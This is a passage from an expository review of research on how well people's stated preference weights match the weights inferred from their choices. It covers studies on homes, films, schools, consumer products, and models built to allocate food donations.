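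In the experiments, the correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. A correlation does not show whether the reported weights are all too high or too low, so Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, this gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films, compared with 0.2 in the invented example.

The correlation of 0.94 is partly due to the participant knowing that traffic counts against a home, which requires little self-knowledge. Without the minus signs, the correlation in the example falls to 0.71. Morris and colleagues also used weights with signs, so their correlations partly reflect this kind of knowledge too.

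People who used only one attribute raised the averages too, because anyone who correctly names that attribute gets a correlation of 1. They made up about half of the participants who chose homes and 15% of those who chose films. Without them, the averages fall only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People could also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. But when the researchers used only each participant's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations still averaged 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

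Participants knew less about their method than about their weights. Only 35% and 36% of those who chose homes, and 47% of those who chose films, reported it correctly. Random guessing among the six methods would have been right one time in six, but participants would have been right about as often as they were if they had all denied using any shortcut, since 40% of them weighed everything. Their reports were still somewhat informative, because people who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who did not. Mistakes about method can matter even if the weights are right, as in the choice between Home A and Home B.

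Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice, or people's ratings of their own insight predicted accuracy, and none did so reliably. A developer therefore can't solve the problem of inaccurate self-reports by trusting only the people who claim to know themselves well.

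### Observers and experts

A participant might report accurate weights without introspection, by noticing a pattern in her own choices or by relying on common knowledge about renting a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and matched each with an earlier participant. The observer saw every pair of options, learned which one the participant had chosen, and clicked on it too. The observer then answered the same questions on the participant's behalf. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the original participants did not.

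The participants' correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. For homes, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much.

This advantage may not come from introspection. A participant may remember earlier choices between real homes, or already know that she hates small ones. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this. People with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than other observers. But they acknowledge that the question is still open. It matters a great deal for theories of the mind, but less for finding out what renters prefer, because a renter who has learned from experience that she can't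 live in a small flat is still a good source on her own preferences.

The results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. As a group, the scientists predicted that 36% of participants would correctly report their decision methods, which was almost exactly right.

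### Choices of schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about self-knowledge. Many American school policies let parents choose a school, on the assumption that parents know what matters to their family. In four experiments, participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools. The schools differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate, average college admission test scores and parent ratings. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

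The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much that person valued every level of every attribute. They then calculated an attribute's weight as the gap in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of the gaps for all the attributes. For example, if the gap for graduation rates is 3 points and the gaps for all seven attributes add up to 12, graduation rates have a weight of 25%.

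The correlation between stated and inferred weights averaged 0.52 in a general sample and a similar 0.54 among parents of high-school-aged children. It averaged 0.48 when the researchers replaced four of the attributes with others, including the crime rate and the emotional support that students reported. In the last experiment, most participants also saw an overall grade for each school, but the correlations still averaged between 0.45 and 0.50. Ratings of importance from 1 to 9 matched the inferred weights no better than percentages did.

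Cash and Oppenheimer compare these figures with a range of 0.40 to 0.70 from earlier work and conclude that people know as little about their weights for schools as for anything else. But the earlier studies compared different ways of eliciting weights, and not all were designed to test self-knowledge. Some of the disagreement they found may come from the methods rather than from people's ignorance of their own choices.

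### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between 0.80 for homes and 0.52 for schools comes from how the researchers calculated the correlations. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across nine attributes, while Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across all participants. The two calculations can produce opposite results from the same data. The table shows three invented parents' weights for graduation rate, test results and ratings by parents, in that order.

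| Parent | Inferred weights (%) | Stated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48, 30, 22 | 52, 30, 18 |
| Ben | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Carla | 52, 30, 18 | 48, 30, 22 |

Each parent knows very well what matters most to them, and the correlation within each person is above 0.99. But Ana says she cares more about graduation rates than Carla does, and their choices suggest the reverse. Across the three parents, the correlation for graduation rates is −1. So people can report their own priorities accurately and still know little about how they differ from other people. Ana's stated weights would work well in a program that picks a school for her, since that depends on what matters most to her. But a survey of which parents care most about graduation rates would get the wrong answer.

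Fourteen choices also give much less precise weights than 100, so even perfect self-reports would not match them exactly. To estimate the effect, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always followed their stated weights. Their correlations averaged only 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three school experiments and 0.69 to 0.75 in the last. Real participants' correlations were clearly lower, but the comparison is somewhat too strict because the simulated people never chose carelessly.

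The subject of the choices probably doesn't explain the difference. In their other article, Cash and Oppenheimer applied almost the same method to homes and found an average correlation of 0.54, similar to that for schools. In a further experiment on homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, the averages were all between 0.48 and 0.51. Simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.59 to 0.65, and the gap between real and simulated people was statistically significant only for homes. The gap was clearer on another measure. Stated and inferred weights predicted different choices 14% to 17% of the time for real participants and 6% to 7% of the time for simulated ones.

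### Stated weights and new choices

A mismatch between stated and inferred weights does not show which better reflects what people want. For schools, the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of cases. Cash and Oppenheimer take this as a sign that parents may choose schools that do not match their priorities. But if the choices reflect what the parents want, they are choosing well and inaccurately describing how they choose.

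The home study provides a better test, because 239 participants came back a day or two later, made 14 new choices and stated their weights again. The stated weights were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions, compared with 0.47 for the inferred weights. The imprecision of measuring weights from only 14 choices explains only part of this difference. In a simulated second session where everyone kept their preferences from the first, the inferred weights correlated at 0.75. People apparently described their preferences more consistently than they applied them, though they could have repeated the same mistaken description.

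Stated weights also predicted the new choices almost as well as inferred ones.

| Weights from the first session | Choices predicted in the first session | Choices predicted in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Stated | 82.5% | 81.5% |

Guessing among three homes would be right a third of the time. The inferred weights predict the choices used to calculate them much better than the stated weights do, but most of that advantage disappears on new choices. The remaining gap of two percentage points is small but statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the stated weights, because the predictions required knowing how each participant ranked the levels of an attribute, such as whether she preferred a medium-sized home to a large one, and the researchers took this from her choices, not her reports.

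Stated and inferred weights both describe how people choose between descriptions, and people may not enjoy what they choose that way. Cash and Oppenheimer had 220 people choose among pop songs described by features such as tempo, length and how easy they are to dance to. The last three descriptions matched real songs, which the participants then heard. Leaving out ties, 40% had chosen the song they enjoyed most, not much more than the third expected from guessing. People whose stated and inferred weights agreed closely were not significantly more likely to have chosen their favourite. Among those who had not chosen their favourite, closer agreement was weakly associated with a smaller loss of enjoyment (a correlation of 0.22), but the researchers had not planned to analyse this group separately.

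### The effect of the task and the subject

Morris and colleagues probably made accurate reports easier by telling participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it later. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris proposes testing directly whether attention helps, by training some people to attend to their own thinking and seeing whether the weights they report then match their choices better. If attention does help, people who choose quickly and without such an instruction may know less about their weights than these participants did.

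Cash and Oppenheimer also argue that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards judging by a single attribute, even if they would not normally choose that way. The many participants who chose homes by one attribute may therefore have been reporting a simple strategy that the experiment encouraged. Morris and colleagues accept that repeated, low-stakes choices could have this effect, but point out that people with more complex strategies were also accurate.

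They also excluded about a fifth of participants. Most of the criteria were ordinary, such as failing comprehension questions or paying little attention, but they also excluded people who gave incoherent answers about whether an attribute made an option better or worse. Those answers are themselves self-reports, so the true average for everyone who took part may be lower.

*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on food choices, reports a less favourable result. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine nutritional and sensory attributes, and also ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. However, Farber could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8% of the participants, and people without one may have had no top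 attribute to report. With only 27 choices per person, it is also hard to tell which attribute mattered most. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because they had concluded from simulations that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number.

Self-knowledge may also depend on how much thought people have given to a subject. Bilovich (2018), in *Beyond Introspection*, asked British shoppers what mattered to them in familiar groceries such as milk and eggs. Different ways of asking produced conflicting answers, even about which attribute was the most important. Shoppers who described themselves as ethical consumers could not correctly report what drove their choices. But Bilovich found that direct and indirect measures of urban Pakistanis' attitudes towards the United States agreed. This may be because people often have to explain their political opinions to others but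 rarely have to explain which milk they buy.

### Conditional preferences

Morris and colleagues did not test whether people can report conditional preferences. Their models treat the value of each attribute as independent of the others, and participants could not indicate otherwise on the rating scales. Suppose a garden is worth 0.8 to a renter on a quiet street and nothing on a busy one, and half of the homes are on each kind of street. A model with a single weight for gardens would estimate that weight at about 0.4. If she has to rate gardens with a single number, she may also choose one near the middle of the scale. Her report would then match the fitted weight and be scored as highly accurate, although neither number shows that she wants a garden only if the street is quiet.

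Morris and colleagues suggest that their figures are a lower bound on people's accuracy, because errors in the models add noise that weakens the correlations. The renter's case is an exception, since the model and the rating scale share the same error and so appear to agree. Such cases may have been rare in these experiments, because the researchers' further analyses indicated that participants did not strongly violate the assumption, and most people presumably like a better kitchen whatever the size of the home. Cash and Oppenheimer acknowledge the same limitation in their study of schools, where a parent might value a high graduation rate only if test scores are also high.

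Before the rating questions, Morris and colleagues asked every participant to describe in their own words how they had chosen. These descriptions could contain conditional rules, but the researchers did not analyse them in the article. If a renter wrote that she wanted a garden only on a quiet street, a researcher could add that rule to the model and see whether it predicted her choices better.

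## Stated importance and choice tasks in consumer research

Market researchers have compared stated and inferred preferences for decades, because asking people what matters to them is cheaper than studying how they judge many products. They usually measure a method's accuracy by its hit rate, which is how often the product it ranks first in a new set is the one the person picks.

Consumer researchers call direct questioning the self-explicated method. Conjoint analysis instead infers the value of each feature from people's ratings of whole products or choices between them. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2000) cite an estimate of 400 commercial conjoint studies a year in the early 1980s and say the number probably passed 1,000 in the 1990s. They attribute this popularity partly to a belief that conjoint analysis predicts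 choices better, but note that empirical comparisons have often not confirmed this.

### One buyer and two laptops

Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, set out the self-explicated calculation. A buyer rates how desirable each level of an attribute is, such as each possible battery life. The researcher rescales these ratings so that her favourite level gets 10 and her least favourite gets 0. She then rates how much she would value going from the worst level of each attribute to the best, and the researcher rescales these importance ratings to add up to 100. The value of a level is

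value = importance × desirability / 10

and a product's score is the sum of the values of its levels.

Suppose a student is looking at laptops that cost $750 to $1,500, run for 2 to 5 hours and weigh 3 to 7 pounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates the importance of price at 8 and of battery life and weight at 6 each. Rescaled to add up to 100, these ratings become 40, 30 and 30. The table shows her desirability ratings in brackets.

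| Attribute | Importance | Laptop A | Value | Laptop B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | $1,000 (8) | 32 | $1,250 (4) | 16 |
| Battery life | 30 | 3.5 hours (6) | 18 | 5 hours (10) | 30 |
| Weight | 30 | 5 pounds (5) | 15 | 3 pounds (10) | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 65 | | 76 |

The method predicts that she will buy B.

In a conjoint study, she would instead rate whole laptops, for example by how likely she would be to buy each one. Say she gives these ratings out of 100:

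| Laptop | Rating |
|---|---|
| $1,000, 5 hours, 3 pounds | 90 |
| $1,000, 3.5 hours, 5 pounds (Laptop A) | 60 |
| $1,250, 5 hours, 5 pounds | 45 |
| $1,250, 3.5 hours, 3 pounds | 35 |

The two cheaper laptops average 75 points and the two more expensive ones average 40. Each price appears once with each battery life and once with each weight, so the effects of battery life and weight cancel out and the lower price must be worth 35 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for the longer battery life and 10 for the lower weight. A laptop with none of these advantages would score 90 − 35 − 20 − 10 = 25. Laptop B has the longer battery life and the lower weight, so it scores 25 + 20 + 10 = 55. Laptop A scores 60, so the method predicts that she will buy A.

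The predictions differ mainly because of weight. According to her stated importance, the lower weight is worth almost as much as the $250 saving (15 points against 16), but according to her ratings of whole laptops, it is worth less than a third as much as the saving. Real conjoint studies collect more answers than this because each answer contains some error. If people choose between products instead of rating them, researchers can estimate the values with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two options.

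### The 1993 national study

*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber, Wittink and colleagues, 1993) compared several methods in a large national study. One was full-profile conjoint analysis, in which people judge products described on every attribute. Another was adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a commercial method that starts with self-explicated ratings and then asks people how strongly they prefer one of two products, such as a light laptop with a short battery life or a heavy one with a long battery life. It uses these answers to adjust the values from the ratings.

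The researchers measured the hit rate and the error in predicted market shares. They predicted the shares with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for several options. If a method predicts that 50% of people will choose a product and 40% do, its error is 10 percentage points. A method can get the market shares exactly right with a hit rate of zero, for example if it predicts that Ana will pick A and Ben will pick B, but Ana picks B and Ben picks A.

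Models that combined different kinds of answers consistently predicted choices better than models built on one kind. ACA outperformed full-profile conjoint analysis when people judged the full profiles without a warm-up. But full-profile conjoint analysis did as well as ACA when the researchers combined the full-profile judgments with ACA's self-explicated ratings. The most accurate method combined the self-explicated ratings, the paired comparisons and the full-profile judgments.

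Huber and colleagues suggest that each task captures a different aspect of how people choose. Combining measurements may also help by reducing error. If two estimates of a weight have independent errors of the same size, their average has half the error variance of either estimate, even if both measure the same thing. The result is therefore a good reason to collect both stated and inferred preferences, but it does not show that either contains information the other could never provide.

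People's full-profile judgments also predicted their choices significantly better when they had done the other tasks first. Someone who has just considered battery life and weight separately may find it easier to judge a whole laptop. The earlier questions could also have changed what people wanted, as writing down their reasons changed students' ratings of jam in Wilson and Schooler's experiment. Either way, a study that always presents one method first may underestimate how well that method predicts choices.

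### Later comparisons with many attributes

Netzer and Srinivasan found no benefit from combining stated importance ratings with choice tasks in a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes. They randomly assigned participants, mostly students, to ACA, a similar program called the fast polyhedral method, or a new kind of self-explicated questionnaire. The first two groups began with ordinary self-explicated ratings, so the researchers could also test how well those ratings alone predicted choices. Before answering any questions, everyone had ranked two sets of four cameras. Guessing would identify a person's favourite in each set 25% of the time.

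| Method | People | Answers used | Favourite predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-explicated | 99 | ratings of levels and importance | 44.9% |
| ACA | 49 | the same ratings and 21 comparisons of products | 39.8% |
| Fast polyhedral method | 50 | the same ratings and 21 comparisons of products | 44.0% |
| Adaptive self-explicated | 52 | ratings of levels, a ranking of attributes and comparisons of attributes | 60.6% |

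Comparing products did not improve on the ratings. It may not have done any harm either, since the small differences among the first three methods were not statistically significant. The ordinary self-explicated ratings also predicted market shares slightly better than the two programs. Their average error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the fast polyhedral method, 11.3 for ACA, and 6.7 for the new questionnaire.

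The new questionnaire is still self-report, but it requires people to weigh attributes against each other. After ranking the attributes, participants divide 100 points between improvements in two of them. The student might split the points 60 to 40 between price and battery life, then 90 to 10 between price and weight. Price is then 1.5 times as important as battery life and 9 times as important as weight, so their importances are 56.25, 37.5 and 6.25. With her desirability ratings unchanged, A now scores 70.6 and B scores 66.3, which reverses the prediction even though she has not judged any laptops.

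A program selects which attributes to compare next. It finds a stretch of the ranking where the importance of several attributes is still uncertain and uses the attribute in the middle for the next question. It estimates the importance of any remaining attributes from their rank.

Netzer and Srinivasan point out that when people rate importance, they can easily call everything important. The importances from the new questionnaire varied about twice as much as those from the other methods. But hit rates did not improve when the researchers mathematically exaggerated the differences between the ordinary importance ratings, so people must also have rated some attributes in the wrong order or misjudged their relative importance. The ranking helped considerably, since the new method predicted 51.9% of favourites with only the ranking and one comparison between attributes.

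In a second experiment, with laptops described by 14 attributes and groups of 65 and 66 people, the new method predicted 54.2% of favourites in sets of four and ACA predicted 46.2%. When the researchers used a statistical procedure that pools information across people, the figures were 55.4% and 51.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A version that asked people to divide points between attributes, but without the ranking or the adaptive choice of questions, predicted 46.1%, no better than ACA.

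These experiments are better evidence about how to ask people for their preferences than about whether to ask. ACA already includes stated preferences, so the experiments did not compare self-report with conjoint analysis alone. Netzer and Srinivasan also designed the winning method. There is evidence that choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose between whole products, can clearly outperform both ACA and self-explicated ratings, but Netzer and Srinivasan left a comparison with it to future research.

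Schlereth, Eckert and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement of preferences with self-explicated approaches*, observe that people often simplify questions that force trade-offs, while ratings without trade-offs don't distinguish enough between attributes. For instance, a participant asked to divide points among attributes might split them evenly every time to save effort. Their method combines both types of question by having people sort the attributes before comparing them. In two studies, it predicted choices well compared with other popular self-explicated methods.

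### When each route does better

The self-explicated method's advantage is clearest when products have many attributes. The laptop study had 14 attributes with 46 levels in total, so the ordinary version of the method needs 60 short ratings, 46 for the levels and 14 for importance. Estimating a separate value for every level from one person's ratings of whole laptops would require at least 33 ratings, and the person would have to read 14 features for each. Netzer and Srinivasan consider full-profile and choice-based conjoint analysis unsuitable for so many attributes because people struggle to take them all in. This objection largely doesn't apply to products with three or four attributes.

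Long questionnaires can also tire people. In the camera study, the adaptive method's hit rate peaked at 64.4% when the researchers used only the first 13 comparisons of attributes, and fell to 60.6% when they used all of them. Netzer and Srinivasan suggest that fatigue may have made the later answers worse. But the hit rates are based on only 104 predictions, two for each of 52 people, so the difference is between 67 and 63 correct predictions and could easily be chance. More clearly, the later questions added little, since the first five comparisons had already produced a hit rate of 60.6%.

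There is less evidence about how familiarity with a product affects accuracy. The improvement after a warm-up in the 1993 study suggests that people judge whole products better once they have thought about the attributes. This may matter most for products they rarely buy. Self-explicated ratings could also be less accurate for unfamiliar products, because someone who has never carried a laptop all day may not know how much its weight matters to her. Netzer and Srinivasan chose products and attributes that mattered to students, so their results may not apply to unfamiliar products. However, Morris and colleagues found that experience with a kind of choice did not reliably make people's stated weights more accurate.

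Both methods usually add up the values of separate attributes. But in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) note growing evidence that consumers use shortcuts, as many of Morris and colleagues' participants did. If the student refuses to consider any laptop above $1,200, for example, B's battery can't make up for its price. She could easily state this limit if asked, but an importance rating for price does not express it.

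### Interactions between attributes

Like the rating scales in Morris and colleagues' study, the ordinary self-explicated questionnaire cannot record a conditional preference. For example, the student might care about weight only if the battery lasts 5 hours, because otherwise she would keep the laptop on her desk.

Conjoint analysis can find such a rule, but only if the researcher includes it in the model and asks about the right products. The student's four ratings fit her conditional rule exactly. Under that rule, a $1,250 laptop with a 3.5-hour battery would score 35 at either weight. The lower price would add 25 points, the longer battery life would add 10, and low weight would add 20 if the battery life is long. Laptop B would then score 35 + 10 + 20 = 65 and beat Laptop A, which still scores 60.

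The simpler model also fitted all four ratings perfectly, but it predicted that she would choose A. A fifth rating could help decide between the simpler model and the conditional rule. For a 5-pound, $1,250 laptop with a 3.5-hour battery, the simpler model predicts a rating of 25 and the conditional rule predicts 35.

This becomes much harder with more attributes. For the 14-attribute laptops, a model that included every interaction between two attributes would need 470 extra terms, far more than anyone could estimate from one person's answers. Researchers therefore have to leave out most interactions or guess which ones matter. Netzer and Srinivasan used separate values for each attribute in all the methods they compared, so their hit rates do not show whether either route can capture conditional preferences.

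### Test choices and real purchases

The test choices in these studies resemble conjoint questions, since people compare products described by lists of attributes. If such lists lead people to look at price first and skip the lower rows, this habit affects both their conjoint answers and their test choices. Predicting the habit then improves a conjoint model's score, even though the habit might disappear in a shop. The similarity probably favours conjoint analysis, which makes the good results of self-explicated methods more impressive. The advantage may be smaller for ACA, because Netzer and Srinivasan's version showed people only two or three attributes at a time, while the test cameras were described by all 12.

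Hit rates also depend on how hard the test is. Netzer and Srinivasan excluded choice sets in which one product was at least as good as another in every respect, because almost any method would predict that people reject the worse one. Their hit rates of 40% to 61% therefore can't be compared directly with the rates above 80% that Cash and Oppenheimer found for choices among three homes described by fewer attributes.

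Even a perfect hit rate on hypothetical choices would not guarantee accurate predictions of purchases, because people in these studies did not spend their own money. Netzer and Srinivasan mention an unpublished study of MBA students' actual job preferences, in which dividing points between attributes again predicted at least as well as ACA. Other researchers have made conjoint questions more realistic by giving participants a chance to win a product they choose. Netzer and Srinivasan expect real stakes to improve their method too, but acknowledge that stakes are harder to add because its questions are about the importance of attributes, not products a participant could win.

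## Two models of each person in a food donation programme

People in the food donation study had more reason to care whether researchers understood their preferences than participants in most of the consumer studies, who had little to lose. The researchers built models of them to vote on where a charity should send its food. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with the charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. When a grocery store has surplus food that is about to expire, it calls the charity. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there.

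Dispatchers each handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would distribute donations more evenly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer neighbourhoods can mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two. The researchers therefore built models of staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. These people were judging what the charity should do, unlike someone choosing a home or a laptop for herself.

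Both kinds of model used the same eight factors.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Travel time | minutes from the donor to the recipient organisation |
| Size | clients the organisation serves each month |
| Food access | normal, low or extremely low in the clients' neighbourhood |
| Income | median household income in that neighbourhood |
| Poverty | share of people there below the poverty line |
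| Last donation | weeks since the organisation last received food |
| Total donations | donations it received in the last three months |
| Donation type | common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy) |

The researchers took these factors from earlier interviews, keeping those that people mentioned most and that had reliable data. They left out whether the recipient was a shelter or a pantry, because participants might have made biased guesses about its clients. Neither model could therefore represent a preference between the two.

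### Building the models

In the first session, 23 participants each made 40 to 50 choices between two randomly generated recipients while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a linear random utility model to each person's choices. This type of model is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

In the second session, participants wrote their scoring rules, tried them on three to five new pairs and adjusted them if they disliked the results. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could retrain each person's fitted model. Fifteen people completed the process, which ended with a test on 50 new comparisons and a blind choice between the two models.

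The written rules often awarded points in steps, whereas the fitted models used straight lines. This difference can matter even if a person knows her priorities well. Suppose a volunteer's rule gives 20 points for a drive of up to 15 minutes and 10 for a longer one, plus 15 points for a poverty rate above 30% and 8 for a lower rate. Organisation A is 14 minutes away and has a poverty rate of 20%, so it gets 28 points. Organisation B is 16 minutes away and has a poverty rate of 35%, so it gets 25. A ranks higher because B loses 10 points for a drive that is two minutes longer.

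A fitted model might instead subtract half a point per minute and add half a point per percentage point of poverty. B then loses 1 point for the longer drive but gains 7.5 for the higher poverty rate, so it finishes 6.5 points ahead. If the volunteer would also pick B, her rule is wrong about this pair because its steps are too crude, although she correctly reported that both factors matter to her.

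### Which model predicted better

On average, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new choices and the written rules predicted 78%. The fitted model was more accurate than the written rules for 10 of the 14 people with test results, less accurate for 3, and equally accurate for 1. The table shows one person from each stakeholder group.

| Participant | Fitted model | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
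| D2, dining manager at a school that donates food | 86% | 68% |
| F3, member of the charity's staff | 92% | 86% |
| R7, delivery manager at a meals service | 74% | 74% |
| V5, volunteer | 56% | 80% |

Lee and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion about accuracy from so few people. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about 9% of the time. The average also depends heavily on two volunteers, V5 and V6, whose rules beat their fitted models by 24 and 20 percentage points. Without them, the fitted models' average advantage would rise from 5 points to 9.

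V5's fitted model did barely better than a coin toss. The researchers noticed that fitted models tended to be inaccurate when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently, and V5 may have been inconsistent too. But V5's test answers must have been fairly consistent, since the written rule predicted 80% of them. When someone's early choices are erratic, a written rule may predict their later choices better than a model fitted to the early ones.

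R7's tie is harder to interpret. R7 may have answered close comparisons inconsistently, so that no model could have predicted much more than 74% of the answers, or may have followed a consistent rule that neither model could express. Repeating some of the pairs would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not report retest consistency.

### Choosing between the models

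Ten of the 15 people chose their fitted model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five chose their own rule. Many of the ten had built the fitted model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the factors with more nuance, or preferred its straight lines to the steps in their own rule.

Four of the five who chose their rule said it was better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what didn't. Their fitted models had learned patterns they disagreed with. For example, a fitted model might keep adding points as organisations got larger, although the participant saw no reason to favour large ones. Such a pattern could come from chance in a small sample of choices, or from a real habit that the person doesn't endorse.

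The fifth was R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry. His fitted model predicted 45 of his 50 answers and his written rule predicted 38, yet he chose the rule. He distrusted his pairwise answers and thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. If he is right, at least some of the answers that only the rule got wrong were his own mistakes, and predicting them raised the fitted model's score.

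F3 made the opposite choice. Comparing pairs of organisations reminded her of her daily work, and she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her operational thinking, but chose the fitted model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

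These choices are weaker evidence than they look. Participants reviewed both models' errors before choosing, so they may have chosen partly on accuracy. The choice was meant to be blind, but someone who had written a rule in steps could easily have recognised the steps on a graph. R2's reason was about how the models were made, so he either recognised his rule or gave the reason after learning which model was which. If all 15 people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would have occurred about 30% of the time.

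### How each method affected the other

Writing a rule changed how some people answered later comparisons. V1, a volunteer, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing the rule, V1 decided that size should not matter, then used the next set of comparisons to check whether this principle held up in new situations. V1's fitted model predicted 90% of the test answers and the rule predicted 76%, but the model was fitted to choices that the rule had partly shaped.

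*WeBuildAI* was designed to encourage this kind of reflection, so a change of mind was a success for the project, though it complicates the comparison of methods. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect their later preferences. The WeBuildAI researchers could reduce this problem for the fitted models by retraining them on later answers. But if someone changed their mind after writing a rule, the rule was out of date by the time of the test.

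The comparisons also influenced the rules, because everyone had practised weighing the factors in at least 40 comparisons before writing a rule. The results therefore don't show how accurate a rule would be without that practice.

Some evidence suggests that fitted models can do well without a written rule. Eight people left the study early, seven of them before writing a rule. The eight people's models averaged 82% accuracy on answers held back from fitting, compared with 83% for those who stayed. But the held-back answers came from the same period as the answers used to fit the models, so this was an easier test than predicting choices made after weeks of reflection.

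As in the consumer studies, the test probably favoured the fitted models because it resembled the comparisons they were fitted to. Many participants said that comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. V1 called writing rules "robotic", and R3, who works at a food pantry, found writing them easier because it took the emotion out of the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that people think in more abstract, idealistic terms when they write rules, and pay more attention to practical constraints when they make comparisons. If so, F3 answered the test in the same practical frame of mind as when she made the comparisons used to fit her model. A test that asked her to choose between two policies for a whole year might have favoured her rule.

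To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to write the rule first or make the comparisons first, and test both models on cases and on general policies.

### Conditional preferences

Both models were additive, so neither could fully represent a conditional preference. Donation type was a partial exception because it can only matter as a condition. The donation is the same whichever organisation receives it, so any points for meat would go to both organisations and cancel out. But a participant might, for instance, send bread to the nearest organisation and meat to the poorest neighbourhood.

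Most participants ignored donation type. For those who considered it, the researchers fitted one model to the choices about common donations and another to those about uncommon ones. Each model had about half as many choices to learn from, but the models were more accurate overall. So at least some people's preferences depended on donation type strongly enough that modelling this improved accuracy. The researchers knew to include donation type because participants had said it mattered or shown that it did while thinking aloud.

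The researchers also searched for conditions without such guidance, using models with squares and products of the factors. These models could have detected, for example, that travel time matters less when poverty is high, but accuracy fell with each step up in complexity. With the seven factors other than donation type, a linear model has 7 weights. Adding all squares and products of pairs raises this to 35, and adding products of three and four factors, including repeats, raises it to 329. Forty or fifty choices are too few to estimate so many weights, so the drop in accuracy does not show that people's preferences were simple.

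Even adding only the squared terms, which need far fewer weights, slightly reduced accuracy, although these terms described some people's preferences better. Several participants, for example, favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. A written rule can express this by giving the most points to the middle of the range, which a straight line cannot do.

People could have written conditional rules as decision trees, in which the answer about one factor determines which factor is considered next. The researchers tried having people make these by hand, but the trees quickly became too convoluted. They used scoring rules instead, so the study could not test how well people state conditional rules.

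### The dispatchers' real decisions

The researchers combined the 23 people's models into an algorithm in which each model ranked the possible recipients and gave more points to those it ranked higher. The staff's models had 46% of the voting power. The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from the charity's records and compared its decisions with those the dispatchers had actually made.

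When dispatchers chose the recipients, the half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of donations, compared with about 20% for the equivalent half under the algorithm. The algorithm also chose recipients in poorer areas, and its median distance was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15.

Part of this difference must reflect the votes of people outside the charity. But Lee and colleagues say the dispatchers had not meant to concentrate donations, and attribute the pattern to factors such as their tendency to remember recently used organisations. A model fitted to the dispatch record would have learned this tendency as if it were a preference. The study's comparisons showed participants how long each organisation had been waiting, so forgetting played no part. Preferences inferred from choices therefore depend on what came to mind when people chose, as well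 as on what they wanted.

### Later studies

*WeBuildAI*'s lead researcher used a similar procedure with 25 shift workers in *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021). Workers first stated how much features of a schedule, such as total hours and weekend shifts, mattered to them. They then compared schedules and reviewed their stated weights alongside the fitted ones. The process helped workers discover their preferences, and the researchers recommend comparisons especially for people whose preferences are not yet well formed or stable. Workers also saw how accurate the fitted model was when they reviewed it, so their approval could have been open to the same influence as in the food study.

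*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) had people explain their values to a dialogue system. Most felt able to put their decision-making into words, though they sometimes relied on intuition. Some changed their approach as they saw a wider range of scenarios, much as V1 did, while others kept to the same rules.

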